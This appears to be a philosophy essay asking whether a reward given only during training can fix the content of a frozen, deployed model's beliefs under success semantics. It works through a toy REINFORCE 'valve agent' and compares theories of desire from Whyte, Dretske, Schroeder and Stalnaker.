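# Whether a Reward Given Only in Training Can Fix What a Deployed Model Believes

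## Belief, reward and a model that has stopped learning

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind that explains a belief's content by the success of the actions the belief helps to cause. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1927, and J. T. Whyte developed it into a full theory from 1990 on. The theory works well enough for people and animals because they have desires. It is harder to apply to artificial systems, many of which have nothing that is plainly a desire. Some do have a reward, a number that scores their outputs during training, and this might play the part that desire plays in people. But once training ends, a model normally has fixed weights and receives no reward, so it is unclear what, on this theory, could make any of its states true or false.

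### Truth conditions and success

A belief's truth condition is how the world must be for the belief to be true. The belief that there is milk in the fridge is true if and only if there is milk in the fridge, no matter who holds it or why. *Truth and Meaning* (Rumfitt 2014) attributes to Ramsey, Arthur Prior and Peter Strawson the view that a belief is true if and only if things are as the person who has it thereby believes them to be. This view explains truth but takes content for granted. It doesn't explain how a state of a brain or a machine comes to have one truth condition rather than another, or any at all, which is the question success semantics tries to answer.

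Beliefs cause action only together with desires. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge and wants some will open the fridge. Someone with the same belief who is about to go away for two weeks, and doesn't want food to go off, will open the fridge and pour the milk down the sink. According to success semantics, a belief's truth condition is whatever would make the actions it causes satisfy the agent's desires. Both people's actions succeed if there is milk in the fridge, so that is the truth condition of their shared belief.

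Here, a person's desires determine what counts as success. If they wanted nothing, opening the fridge would be neither a success nor a failure, so the presence of milk could not be a condition of success.

### How a model learns, and when it stops

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes those weights. A language model is first pre-trained to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a model behaves after this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and a good deal of stray web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

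That further training is fine-tuning, which Lambert divides into three methods. Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict text, but on examples of the wanted format. The other two methods use reward. In preference tuning, people compare or rate outputs, their judgments train a second network called a reward model, and that network's scores drive the changes to the weights. The newest method applies reinforcement learning in domains where answers can be verified, such as arithmetic. The difference between the stages also matters to philosophers discussing belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that merely pre-trained models have no beliefs, but replies that this would not rule out beliefs in models later adjusted using human feedback, because such feedback can reward truthful answers.

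After training, developers deploy the model and usually freeze it, which means that its weights no longer change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix". They trace it through the history of reinforcement learning, from the backgammon program TD-Gammon to AlphaGo, which played Lee Sedol with a policy that no longer learned. (A policy is a system's dispositions to produce particular outputs given particular inputs.) They think this is a bad habit and give counterexamples. The code-completion system Cursor Tab went through a cycle of deployment, data collection and update every two hours or less, and in 2021 the ride company Lyft deployed a matching algorithm that kept learning from the rides it arranged. So a deployed model can keep learning, though developers commonly freeze it for practical reasons.

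A model can still receive some kinds of feedback after its weights are frozen. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that makes memory systems for AI, gave frozen language models an external store of notes. After each simulated customer conversation, the model was told whether it had succeeded and wrote down a lesson that it could look up on a later attempt. On a set of banking tasks, Mistral Large reached 1.6 times its baseline rate of single-trial success with only this one-bit verdict, and 2.6 times when failures also came with the verified solution. The model received the verdict as text, in the same way as a customer's question, whereas reward in the sense that matters below is a number that sets the size and direction of a weight update.

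### The valve agent

A much smaller system is a better place to start than a large language model because it isolates the problem. Large language models have already learned from a great deal of text about what people want before they receive any reward.

The valve agent can either open or shut the drain of a water tank. It has a single internal unit, U, which is either on or off. A sensor near the rim of the tank switches U on when water touches it, so U is mostly on when the tank is full, though a splash can also trip the sensor. During training, a separate program reads the true water level from a gauge that isn't connected to the agent. The program gives a reward of 1 if the agent opened the drain when the tank was full or shut it when the tank was not full, and 0 otherwise.

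At the start the agent acts at random. One weight, θ, governs what it does when U is on (a second weight, for when U is off, learns in the same manner and can be left aside). The probability of opening the drain is p = σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−θ), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. With θ = 0, p is 0.50. After each action, training changes the weight by this rule:

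θ ← θ + α · r · ∇log π(a)

Here r is the reward, α is a learning rate that scales every step, and π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The last factor, ∇log π(a), is the derivative of log π(a) with respect to θ, and it is positive when a higher θ would make the action more likely. For the valve agent, this factor is 1 − p after the agent opens the valve and −p after the agent shuts it. The rule is the simplest member of a family that Williams (1992) named REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

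Suppose α = 1 and U comes on twice with the tank full. The agent happens to open the drain both times, and each opening earns r = 1.

| | θ | p, the probability of opening when U is on |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.50 |
| After one rewarded opening | 0 + (1 − 0.50) = 0.50 | 0.62 |
| After two rewarded openings | 0.50 + (1 − 0.62) = 0.88 | 0.71 |

The steps shrink as p rises, since there is less left to learn. Ten rewarded openings in a row would bring p to about 0.91.

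Under this rule, a mistake does not change θ: if the agent opens the drain when the tank is not full, r is 0, so the product is 0. θ falls only when the agent is rewarded for the other action. Suppose that after the two openings a splash turns U on, the tank is half empty, and the agent shuts the drain. The agent earns 1, θ falls by 0.71 to 0.17, and p drops back to 0.54. The disposition left by training therefore depends on how often the tank is full when U is on. If it is full in a share q of those cases, the average change in θ per trial is (2q − 1) · p · (1 − p), which is positive whenever q is above one half. This agrees with Williams's theorem that, for every rule in this family with a single learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward.

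In *Lecture 20*, a set of slides for a course on neural networks, Grosse and Ba apply the same rule to a program that classifies images of digits, again with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They compare it with supervised training, in which the update contains the correct label. With reward, the formula uses the program's own answer in place of the label and multiplies the result by the score. The valve agent's update likewise contains what the agent did and how it scored, but not what it should have done or how full the tank was.

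Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reserves the word "agent" for systems whose learning takes account of how their outputs affect their later inputs. The valve agent falls somewhat short of this standard because it gets credit for one action at a time. It would come closer if a single reward arrived at the end of a long episode and credited every action in it, and Williams also describes the rule for this. The reward would still go to the same place, which is what matters here.

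### Where the reward enters

The formula for acting is p = σ(θ), where U determines whether θ applies. The reward r appears only in the update formula, and it affects the agent only by changing θ. When U next comes on, the agent acts on the new weight, and its inputs include no record of any reward.

Textbook diagrams can mislead on this point because they show an arrow labelled "reward" going into a box labelled "agent". The box stands for the whole learning system, including the procedure that changes the weights. In Williams too, the signal r goes to every unit in the network, but it is kept separate from the input each unit uses to compute its output. So we can say that the valve agent receives reward in training, provided we mean only that reward changes its weights.

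The distinction is less clear in other designs. Commenters on *Models don't get reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that many reinforcement learning systems also contain a value function, which is trained directly on reward to predict it. The value function often shares weights with the part that chooses actions. One participant also mentioned Decision Transformers, which take a reward figure as an input. In use, though, the operator picks that figure as a target instead of computing it by scoring what the system did. By stipulation, the valve agent has neither a value function nor a reward input.

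Once the engineers are satisfied, they deploy the model. They fix θ at its final value, unplug the gauge and delete the program that computed the reward. When U comes on, the drain opens, as it did the day before. But nothing computes r any more, and there are no more updates for it to affect.

### The argument

It is natural to think that U, when on, amounts to something like a belief that the tank is full. Success semantics appears to support this while training lasts, if reward counts as the thing desired: opening the drain earns reward if the tank is full, so a full tank is what would make the action succeed. After deployment the same reasoning seems to have lost one of its parts. Set out in steps, the difficulty is this:

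1. Success semantics needs a desire to fix the content of a belief. Where there is no desire, it assigns no truth condition.
2. In a system like the valve agent, the only candidate for the part of desire is the reward.
3. A frozen model receives no reward.
4. Whatever plays the part of desire must be present when the belief causes the action.
5. So the states of a frozen model have no belief content by this route.

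The argument needs premise 4, though it would be easy to leave it unstated. The first three premises alone allow a reward from last month to fix what U means today.

The conclusion is strange because it means that U has a truth condition just after the valve agent's last update but has none a minute later, when the reward program is gone. The agent's weight and wiring are the same at both times, and so is everything it would do with the drain.

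One way out is to deny premise 2 and locate the desire in the agent's current dispositions. On this dispositional reading, a frozen model's desire consists in what it is disposed to do now, or in what it would do if someone resumed its training. Freezing doesn't change the first kind of disposition. The second also remains, because it is still true that the model would act that way if training resumed, even if training never resumes.

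Premise 2 can also be doubted on the ground that reward was never a desire. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) argues that a reward of "7" means nothing until someone interprets it, for instance as standing for a preference among ways of behaving. If that is right, reward must get its content from somewhere else before it can give any to U. On its own, this objection does not show that U has content in the frozen model, since it implies that U would have lacked content by this route during training too.

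The historical reading keeps reward in the role of desire but denies premise 4. Past reward fixed the truth condition of U, and U keeps it for as long as the weights that reward shaped stay in place. Even training gives some reason to doubt premise 4, because the program computes the reward only after the drain has moved, so the reward for an opening does not yet exist when U causes it. Butlin takes a similar line on whether a system that can no longer learn is still an agent. Butlin prefers to tie agency to how the system's outputs came about, rather than to a present capacity to learn, which freezing would end. On this view, a frozen system remains an agent because learning still explains what it does. This is a claim about agency, and extending it to truth conditions takes further argument.

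Denying premise 3 achieves less than it seems to. Behdin and colleagues are right that a score is often still available after deployment, but in Cursor Tab the score kept changing the weights, so that model was not frozen. Tablan and colleagues did give feedback to a frozen model, but as something to read. Counting that as reward changes what the word means, and would still not help the valve agent, which has no memory to consult.

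The remaining options are to reject premise 1 or accept the conclusion. Someone could reject premise 1 by revising success semantics so that it no longer needs a desire, though it is hard to see what "success" would then mean. Accepting the conclusion rules out content only "by this route", so U might still have content on other grounds. It would according to teleosemantics, which holds that content depends on what a state, or the system that uses it, was selected or trained to do. But accepting the conclusion means giving up on success semantics for nearly every trained system in use, including those whose behaviour makes it most natural to say they have beliefs.

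## How success semantics derives belief content from desire

Premise 4 of that argument was that whatever plays the part of desire must be present when the belief causes the action. Whether success semantics requires this depends on how Ramsey and Whyte built the theory, and especially on what Whyte thought makes a state a desire for one thing rather than another.

### Useful actions and fulfilled desires

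Ramsey gave his version in "Facts and Propositions" (1927). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, it began with his reading of the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce and of Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). Ramsey's example is a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. This behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that we might call it a belief that they are poisonous. Nanay (2012) points out in *Success semantics* that Ramsey did not want to extend this suggestion to beliefs that people put into words and consciously assert.

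The word "useful" leaves something open, because avoiding poison is useful to a chicken whether or not the chicken wants anything. Mellor (1998), in *Ramsey, Frank Plumpton*, explains Ramsey's idea in terms of desire: what matters is how we act and whether our actions fulfil our desires. Whyte took the same line in "Success Semantics" (1990) and applied it to all beliefs. The belief principle, as we can call it, is roughly this:

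> A state is a belief that P if, together with whatever the agent desires, it would cause actions that would fulfil those desires if P were true.

Whyte's own wording is stronger, requiring the truth of a belief to guarantee success for any desire that could combine with the belief to produce action. The word "any" matters because different desires can require different things for success. Someone who wants a pleasant drink needs the milk in the fridge to be fresh, but freshness makes no difference to someone who only wants to pour the milk away. Freshness is therefore not part of what either person believes when they believe that there is milk in the fridge.

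A belief seldom causes an action on its own. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, gives the example of someone who wants bread and believes that a nearby store is a bakery. To go and buy some, they must also believe that the store is open and that they have enough money, and if either belief is false, the trip may fail even though the store is a bakery. Whyte's solution was to start with the whole set of beliefs behind an action, because the action is guaranteed to succeed if they are all true. The content of a single belief is then what all the sets it could belong to have in common. If the same person wanted a recipe for bread, the belief about the bakery might lead them to phone a friend who works there. Only the purchase depends on the store being open, and only the phone call depends on the friend's expertise, but both depend on the store being a bakery, so that is the content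 of the belief.

The principle also allows for false beliefs. Someone who mistakes a cat for a dog in the dark may put out dog food. The action fails, but we can still say that it would have succeeded if the animal had been a dog. We would also like to say what would have made the valve agent's action succeed when a splash turns U on and the agent opens the drain of a half-empty tank.

### When true beliefs are not enough

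Robert Brandom and Simon Blackburn both challenged the claim that true beliefs guarantee success, using cases in which someone whose beliefs are all true still fails. In Nanay's example of such a case, a person knows that there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard but doesn't know that the cupboard is locked. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, so the person at the locked cupboard did have a false belief.

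Nanay argues that this "no-impediment belief" cannot do what Whyte wants. To attempt something, we only need to not believe that we will fail, and people often attempt things when they doubt that they will succeed. They may believe that they have a chance, but that belief can be true even when they fail. Whyte could instead define the no-impediment belief as whichever belief, if true, would guarantee success when added to the others. But then true beliefs would guarantee success by definition, and we would learn nothing about what any of them means.

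A related worry is that a single no-impediment belief behind every action would have no particular content. Whyte answered this in 1997 by giving each action its own belief, of the form "if these things are so and I do this, I will get that". Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel defend a similar view. They argue that a door looks as if it can be opened, which is why we are surprised when it doesn't open. Shojaeenejad finds this plausible for doors but doubts that a store's location looks like a way to get bread.

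False beliefs can also lead to success because, as Anandi Hattiangadi wrote in 2007, "we can also succeed through good fortune". Whyte's answer was that a false belief would lead to failure in combination with some other desire, and that only true beliefs guarantee success. This answer works only if true beliefs do guarantee success.

Nanay therefore gives up the guarantee. He also restricts the theory to the immediate mental antecedents of action, which he calls "pragmatic representations". When someone reaches for an apple, these represent what the movement has to fit, such as where the apple is and how big and heavy it is. They differ from beliefs. Someone who has practised throwing a basketball in goggles that shift everything to the left will miss at first after taking the goggles off, although their beliefs about where the basket is have not changed. According to Nanay, the correctness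 condition of a pragmatic representation is the condition that raises the probability that the action will succeed, regardless of what else is going on in the agent's mind. Representing the apple's position correctly helps with reaching as well as grasping, so Nanay adds that the relevant action must not be part of a larger one that the representation helps in the same way.

Shojaeenejad thinks probability can replace the guarantee in Whyte's full theory too, not just for simple states. But González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, considers the problems of success semantics unsolved.

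U looks like a good candidate for a pragmatic representation, because it comes immediately before the action and the valve agent has no other beliefs to interfere with it. But Nanay's version still needs something like a desire. If the action is simply opening the drain, it succeeds when the drain opens, and that is no more likely with a full tank than with a half-empty one. The water level matters only if success requires something more, such as earning a reward. We still need to know whether reward, or anything else, can set the standard of success.

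### The desire principle and the circle

For people, the standard is what they desire, so the theory has to explain what makes a state a desire for one outcome rather than another. Whyte considered a desire principle that mirrors the one for belief:

> A state is a desire for O if, together with whatever the agent believes, it would cause actions that bring about O provided those beliefs are true.

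Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, doubts this principle even by itself, because actions based on true beliefs also bring about many things that nobody wanted, as when opening the fridge lets the cold air out.

A more serious difficulty is that the two principles together are circular. We work out what someone believes about the milk by asking what would fulfil their desire for milk. But we work out that the desire is for milk by asking what their actions would bring about if their belief about the milk were true. So we can't use the principles to identify either the belief or the desire unless we already know the other.

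Defining two things in terms of each other isn't always a mistake. Philosophers often define the terms of a theory all at once, by describing a network of causes and effects and saying that the terms refer to whatever occupies the places in it. Shojaeenejad considers this defence, which goes back to Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis, and thinks the two principles describe too little for it to work. They amount to the claim that two kinds of state combine to cause behaviour which gives one kind a certain property, fulfilment, when the other kind has another property, truth. We could not tell from this description alone which states were the beliefs and which were the desires.

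Dokic and Engel think the circle is harmless as long as we have independent evidence about what someone believes or wants. For example, we could find out that a person is thirsty and infer what they believe about the milk. Shojaeenejad objects that this turns success semantics into a method for discovering what people believe. Whyte wanted an account of what it is to believe something.

### Desires that go away

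In "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991), Whyte tried to break the circle by finding basic desires, whose content doesn't depend on any belief. Whyte started from Russell's idea that a desire goes away when we get what we want. This is too simple as it stands because, as Chandler notes, a glass of sour milk can end a hungry person's desire for food even though it isn't what they wanted.

(The opposite case, in which someone drinks a cup of tea and still wants tea, worried Whyte less. The first desire has gone, and the person now has a new one for a second cup.)

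To deal with the sour milk, Whyte added that the outcome must also reinforce the behaviour that led to it. Suppose someone who is hungry late at night finds a restaurant that is still open. The meal makes the hunger go away, and it also makes the person more likely to go to that restaurant the next time they are hungry at that hour. A disgusting video might get rid of the hunger just as well, but it would not make the person more likely to watch such videos when hungry. Chandler sets out the resulting account in a form that Whyte's paper does not have. An outcome G is what fulfils a desire D if and only if:

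1. there is an action A such that D causes A, A causes G, and G makes D go away; and
2. D's going away raises the probability that D will cause A in the future.

The second condition, the reinforcement clause, does not refer to anyone's beliefs, so Whyte could hope to use it to avoid the circularity.

Chandler's wording is about what happens, but Shojaeenejad stresses that Whyte's idea concerns what *would* happen. Someone who has never tasted chocolate and never will can still want it, as long as getting chocolate would end the desire and reinforce whatever led to it. Fred Dretske, by contrast, had explained the content of some desires in 1988 by the reinforcement an agent had actually undergone.

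Not every desire can be basic, because people want some things that will happen only after they die, such as being cremated or having their distant descendants prosper, and these outcomes cannot reinforce anything in them. Whyte planned to use the account of basic desires to give the content of a few desires, then the belief principle to derive the content of some beliefs from those desires, and finally the desire principle to derive the content of the remaining desires from those beliefs.

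### Imitation cherries

Whyte saw two problems with the account, even for a desire as simple as the desire for cherries. Suppose someone wants real cherries, perhaps because they think real ones are healthier, but cannot tell them from good imitations. Eating an imitation ends the desire and makes the person more likely to return to the same seller. The account then wrongly implies that the person wanted either cherries or imitations. The other problem is that a desire can be fulfilled without reinforcing anything. If someone pushes cherries into a paralysed person's mouth and works their jaws, the person eats cherries but has done nothing for the cherries to reinforce.

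Whyte responded that a basic desire is for whatever would end it and reinforce the behaviour under normal conditions. But "normal" is hard to define. If normal conditions are those in which an outcome reinforces behaviour just when it fulfils the desire, the explanation is circular again. Normal conditions also can't be the ones that usually hold, because a mistake can be common. For example, most of the cherries on sale might be imitations. Whyte proposed that an outcome fulfils a basic desire only if it would go on ending the desire and reinforcing the behaviour however much the agent's perception improved. A person with a finer sense of taste would notice the imitation and would not go back to the seller. Theories based on natural selection or learning instead define conditions as normal if they resemble those in which the selection took place.

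Hattiangadi replied that this too is circular, since to decide what counts as an improvement, "assumptions have to be made about what I want". Shojaeenejad thinks the circularity is less obvious. Whyte could count any increase in the ability to tell things apart as an improvement, without asking what the person wants, but then far too much would count. How someone would react if they could perceive microscopic events has nothing to do with their desire for cherries. We can pick out telling cherries from imitations as the ability that matters only because we already know that the desire is for cherries.

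Better perception might also change what the person wants. Someone who now enjoys any cherry might, with a more sensitive palate, want only cherries of a particular acidity. Ordinary cherries would then stop satisfying the desire, although they are what the person wants now. Better perception also doesn't help with the paralysed person, who has still done nothing that the cherries could reinforce.

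### Starting from the taste

Shojaeenejad responds that cherries were the wrong example. Whether a desire for real cherries goes away depends on whether the person believes they have eaten some, so the desire is not really basic. But an imitation that produces the taste of cherries does fulfil a desire for a cherry-like taste, and the person needn't have any view about what they are eating or even about what they want. An infant or a vole could have such a desire, which Shojaeenejad called an "immediate desire". In a 2023 paper in *Dialogue*, Howard Nye and Shojaeenejad call these states sensory inclinations, and include the urges that go with itches, hunger and thirst.

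Because these inclinations are towards a state of the agent itself, what reinforces the behaviour is also what fulfils the desire, and there is no need to appeal to normal conditions. To cover the paralysed person, Shojaeenejad weakens the clause slightly, so that the taste only has to *tend* to reinforce whatever the agent did to bring it about. If the person had got the taste by pressing a button, it would have made them more likely to press the button again.

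The rest of the theory proceeds in levels. The first-level beliefs are those that combine with sensory inclinations, such as the belief that something in the fridge tastes like cherries. These beliefs can be false, because the fridge may be empty, but an agent can't use them to distinguish cherries from imitations. If a computer program fed the same sensations to a brain in a vat, with the same connections between action and taste, the brain's first-level beliefs would be about features of the program. Nye and Shojaeenejad accept this, and expect an agent to tell such things apart only at higher levels, once it can represent what causes what.

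The proposal may also help with an objection from Chandler. Suppose the reinforcement clause has given us the content of someone's desire to eat chocolate, and we now want the content of their belief that there is chocolate in the fridge. The belief principle covers *any* desire with which this belief could cause an action, and one of these might be a desire to keep chocolate away from the children. We would need to know the content of that desire first, and we don't. If the belief could act only with the desire to eat chocolate, we could work out the belief's content, but it would combine with no other desire whose content we could then determine, so the construction would stop.

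This seems right about Whyte's plan as he stated it. Shojaeenejad's first level avoids the difficulty because it defines the content of beliefs only by how they combine with immediate desires, which already have content. But "any desire" then covers only immediate desires, so a first-level belief has coarser content than Whyte would have given it. This matters little for the valve agent, which has one candidate for a desire and one state, U, that we want to interpret, so there are no further desires to account for.

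### The reinforcement clause and the frozen agent

During training, opening the drain while the tank is full makes the agent more likely to open it the next time U is on, whereas opening it while the tank is half-empty has no such effect. So only the first outcome satisfies the reinforcement clause. If we treat that outcome as what a desire is for, the belief principle gives U the truth condition that the tank is full.

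Whyte's other condition, that the desire should go away, fits the valve agent less well. Nothing in the agent builds up before the reward and subsides after it, as hunger does with a meal. This is a reason to doubt that reward amounts to a desire, but it doesn't affect whether the reinforcement clause is true of the agent.

The agent's case is easier in one respect than that of the person who buys imitation cherries. The agent's sensor can't distinguish a splash from a full tank, but the reward depends on the gauge, which can. We therefore don't have to imagine the agent with a better sensor to get the right answer.

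If the engineers now freeze the agent, no outcome will reinforce anything it does. When the tank fills, U comes on and the drain opens, but the agent is exactly as likely to open the drain next time as it was before. The same would be true if the tank had been half empty or the water had run somewhere else. Read literally, the reinforcement clause is therefore false of the frozen agent whichever outcome we choose. The agent then has no basic desire, so the belief principle has nothing from which to derive a truth condition for U.

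Whyte's account is about what would happen, so it allows for a desire that nothing ever fulfils. But it still requires that the right outcome would reinforce the agent's behaviour, and no outcome would reinforce the frozen agent's. Shojaeenejad's weaker wording, on which the outcome only has to tend to reinforce behaviour, doesn't cover the frozen agent either, because it can't learn from opening and shutting the drain, however often it does so. This makes it different from the paralysed person, who can still learn but has done nothing to learn from.

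The theory conflicts with the frozen model because Whyte's account of basic desires makes content depend on what would reinforce the agent's behaviour now. That account is also the best reason within the theory for accepting premise 4. Ramsey's example and the belief principle don't require this dependence. Ramsey's chicken only has to act in a way that is useful if the caterpillars are poisonous. The belief principle requires desires to have content but sets no condition on how they get it, and U would still cause the same openings as before.

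The same clause gives odd results for people. Imagine a drug whose only effect is that, for an hour, nothing a person does can strengthen or weaken their habits. Someone who took it while hungry would still go to a restaurant, order and eat, and it would be strange to say they didn't want food during that hour. So, read literally, the clause is probably too strong for human desires as well. We could weaken it by asking what would happen once the drug wore off or, for the valve agent, if training resumed. Or we could say that the hunger is for food because food has ended it and reinforced eating in the past, which would bring the account closer to Dretske's.

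## Whether a training reward is a desire

Whyte tied basic desires to reinforcement, and in the valve agent, reward does the reinforcing. Reward therefore looks like the natural substitute for desire, and according to premise 2 of the argument, it is the only candidate. But people use "reward" for several different things, and not all of them could do what a desire does.

### Reward functions, rewards and goals

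The *reward function* is the rule the engineers' program uses to score each action. A *reward received* is a number the program produces on one occasion, such as the 1 that followed the agent's first opening. These rewards give the agent a *disposition*, in this case a tendency to open the drain when U comes on. A *goal representation* is a state inside a system that stands for an outcome to bring about. The valve agent doesn't have one, but some AI systems keep their goals in a text file.

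In success semantics, a desire combines with beliefs to cause actions and sets the standard by which those actions succeed or fail. When someone wants milk, a single state does both. The valve agent's disposition to open the drain causes the opening, but it doesn't make the opening a failure when the tank is half empty. The reward function distinguishes good openings from bad ones, but it isn't a state of the agent. Butlin, following the usual definition in machine learning, counts it as part of the environment.

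A reward does neither job, because the model receives it after acting. In the example of the person who wants milk, the reward resembles getting the milk, if it resembles anything. A goal representation could do both jobs, but only if it already has content, and success semantics would then have to explain where that content came from.

So if anything about reward serves as the valve agent's desire, it must be the reward function together with whatever connects that function to the agent's behaviour, which in training is the update rule.

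### Desire as readiness to learn

Dretske's account of desire, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), starts from what makes an outcome reinforcing. A hungry bird that pecks at a red pellet and finds it good to eat will peck at red pellets more often. If the bird had just eaten, the same pellet would have taught it little. Hunger is what Dretske calls a state of receptivity. It makes the bird ready for food to reinforce whatever it was doing, and that is why it is a desire for food. Dretske also needs the reinforcement to have happened, because hunger makes the bird peck now only as a result of the meals that pecking brought before. (By the same learning, according to Dretske, the state of the bird's visual system that responds to red pellets comes to represent them.)

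Butlin argued in "Why Hunger is not a Desire" (2017) that we should distinguish desires sharply from basic drives such as the drive for food. Whether hunger is a desire or a drive matters little to success semantics, since both make some outcomes count as success and others as failure. The valve agent doesn't even have a drive that comes and goes, because its receptivity lies in the update rule, which stays on throughout training.

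Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) ties desire to reward in another way. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* explains that, on this theory, desire is linked to action, pleasure and reward, but only the link to reward makes it a desire. To desire P is to "constitute P as a reward", which means that representing P as having come about tends to produce a learning signal in the agent.

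Tan's case for separating reward from pleasure includes an experiment in which people with heroin addiction pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get 3.75 milligrams of morphine, even though they rated that dose as worthless in a separate test. They would not do this for saline. The evidence about learning signals comes from rats that heard a tone and then received stimulation in the brain areas that release dopamine. Their auditory cortex became better at picking up tones of that frequency, but not when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there.

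Reinforcement learning has a close counterpart to this signal. In the method called Q-learning, as Butlin describes it, a system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the agent has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Suppose the valve agent had a second part that predicted a reward of 0.7 for opening the drain when U is on. The agent gets credit for one action at a time, so the γQ(s′, a′) term drops out. The error would be 0.3 if opening the drain earned 1, and −0.7 if it earned 0.

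Tan concludes that actor-critic systems can have desires. In these systems, an actor chooses actions, while a critic predicts reward and produces the learning signal. The original valve agent has no critic and, more importantly, no state that represents a full tank being drained. The gauge and the program keep track of that, but neither is connected to the agent. On Schroeder's theory, then, the agent by itself has no desire even in training.

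### What freezing removes

The effect of freezing on either kind of desire depends on how the engineers do it. In the first case, they leave everything running but the tank never fills again. No opening will earn a reward, but one would if the tank were full. Both theories can allow that the desire remains, because an agent can be receptive to something, or tend to produce a signal in response to it, even if the occasion never arises. Dretske would still need some past reinforcement to explain what the agent does.

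Suppose the engineers keep the gauge and the program but set the learning rate, α, to 0. The program still produces 1s and 0s, but θ never changes. The agent is no longer receptive in Dretske's sense, since no outcome can reinforce anything. Schroeder's theory could still attribute a desire to this system, provided the system can represent the outcome. The theory requires a learning signal, and a signal arguably remains a learning signal when something blocks its usual effect, as happened in the rats whose receptors the experimenters blocked. The same reasoning applies to the hungry person who took the drug that stops habits from changing. If the drug acts after the signal, Schroeder can say that the person still wants food.

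Ordinary deployment goes further than either case because it leaves the valve agent without the capacity itself. Likewise, a company that deploys a language model normally runs the trained weights without the reward model or the code that updated them. A retained but unused capacity would satisfy both theories, but most frozen models don't retain one. The engineers may be able to rebuild the program, but their ability to do so isn't a capacity of the deployed system.

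The closest human case may be Parkinson's disease, which kills many of the cells that release dopamine. People with the disease still want things, but the loss of cells is only partial and often brings apathy, so the comparison gives little support to either side.

### Desire as a disposition to act

The theory that Schroeder opposes defines desire without reference to learning. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote Robert Stalnaker's version, according to which desiring P means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. Freezing a model would not end such a desire, because the model would keep its dispositions.

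Stalnaker's formula closely resembles Whyte's desire principle and is paired with a matching formula for belief, so it has the same circularity. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that on theories of this type a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. This may well be right, but it assumes we know the agent's goals. We would have to infer the valve agent's goals from a single tendency, which is to open the drain when U is on. That tendency would serve the goal of emptying full tanks if U means that the tank is full, or the goal of draining splashed tanks if U means that there has been a splash.

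Tan discusses Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that can't move but feel hope when the sun comes out and dread before a storm. If they want sunshine, then a desire needs no disposition to act. Tan uses them to show that a reward needn't strengthen any behaviour either, which would also count against Dretske and Whyte. But the Weather Watchers don't help us here, because success semantics doesn't apply to the beliefs of a creature that never acts.

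### A reward that comes too late

Butlin's talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* is about whether AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad. He considers a network in which signals run one way, from input to output, and which learns from reward without using a model of its environment. The reward arrives and changes the weights only after the network has processed an input and produced an output, so it can't affect how the network processed that input. Butlin concludes that the network has no good or bad experience of the input, assuming that such an experience would have to arise during the processing.

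Butlin's conclusion is about experience, but the point about timing, which already gave some reason to doubt premise 4, also applies to desire. Anyone who insists that the reward itself must be present when the agent acts would have to deny U content in training too. The argument does not rule out the reward function, which was the same before and after the drain opened. It also does not rule out earlier rewards, which affected how the agent processed the input by setting θ.

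Butlin gives examples to which the argument doesn't apply. One is a model that takes past rewards as input. Another is AlphaGo's value network, which scores positions the game might reach and so affects which move the program makes. It does this in deployment, without any reward or learning. By contrast, Butlin thinks the action values a Q-learning network produces are more like feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of the evaluation and don't feed into any further thinking.

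The value network is a better candidate for the role of desire than any reward, because it is inside the frozen system, ranks outcomes, and helps cause the moves. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, also argues that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment are capable of something we could reasonably call acting for reasons. So premise 2 is false of AlphaGo. But the network's scores are just numbers, and we probably couldn't say that they estimate the chance of *winning* without mentioning how training produced them. Premise 2 still holds for the valve agent, which never compares outcomes.

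### Radioman

Systems with explicit goals might seem to avoid the problem. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that stores its memories, plans and goals as text. The best-known examples are the characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. One character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the others and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most theories of desire, such an agent wants to hold the party.

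Butlin replied to an earlier manuscript of theirs in "The agency in language agents", published in *Inquiry*. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin accepts that the Smallville characters are agents and that they represent goals. This even puts them a step closer to having desires than animals or ordinary reinforcement learners, whose goals are only implicit in their reward signals. But Butlin denies that representing a goal is enough for desiring it.

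The argument relies on a character from the philosopher Warren Quinn, usually called Radioman, whose strange state makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He sees nothing good about turning radios on, and the state is unconnected to anything else he cares about. Smithies and Weiss stress that he is not disposed to feel attracted to turning them on. Most people who hear the story think that he has no reason to do it, and so that his state lacks something that ordinary desires have.

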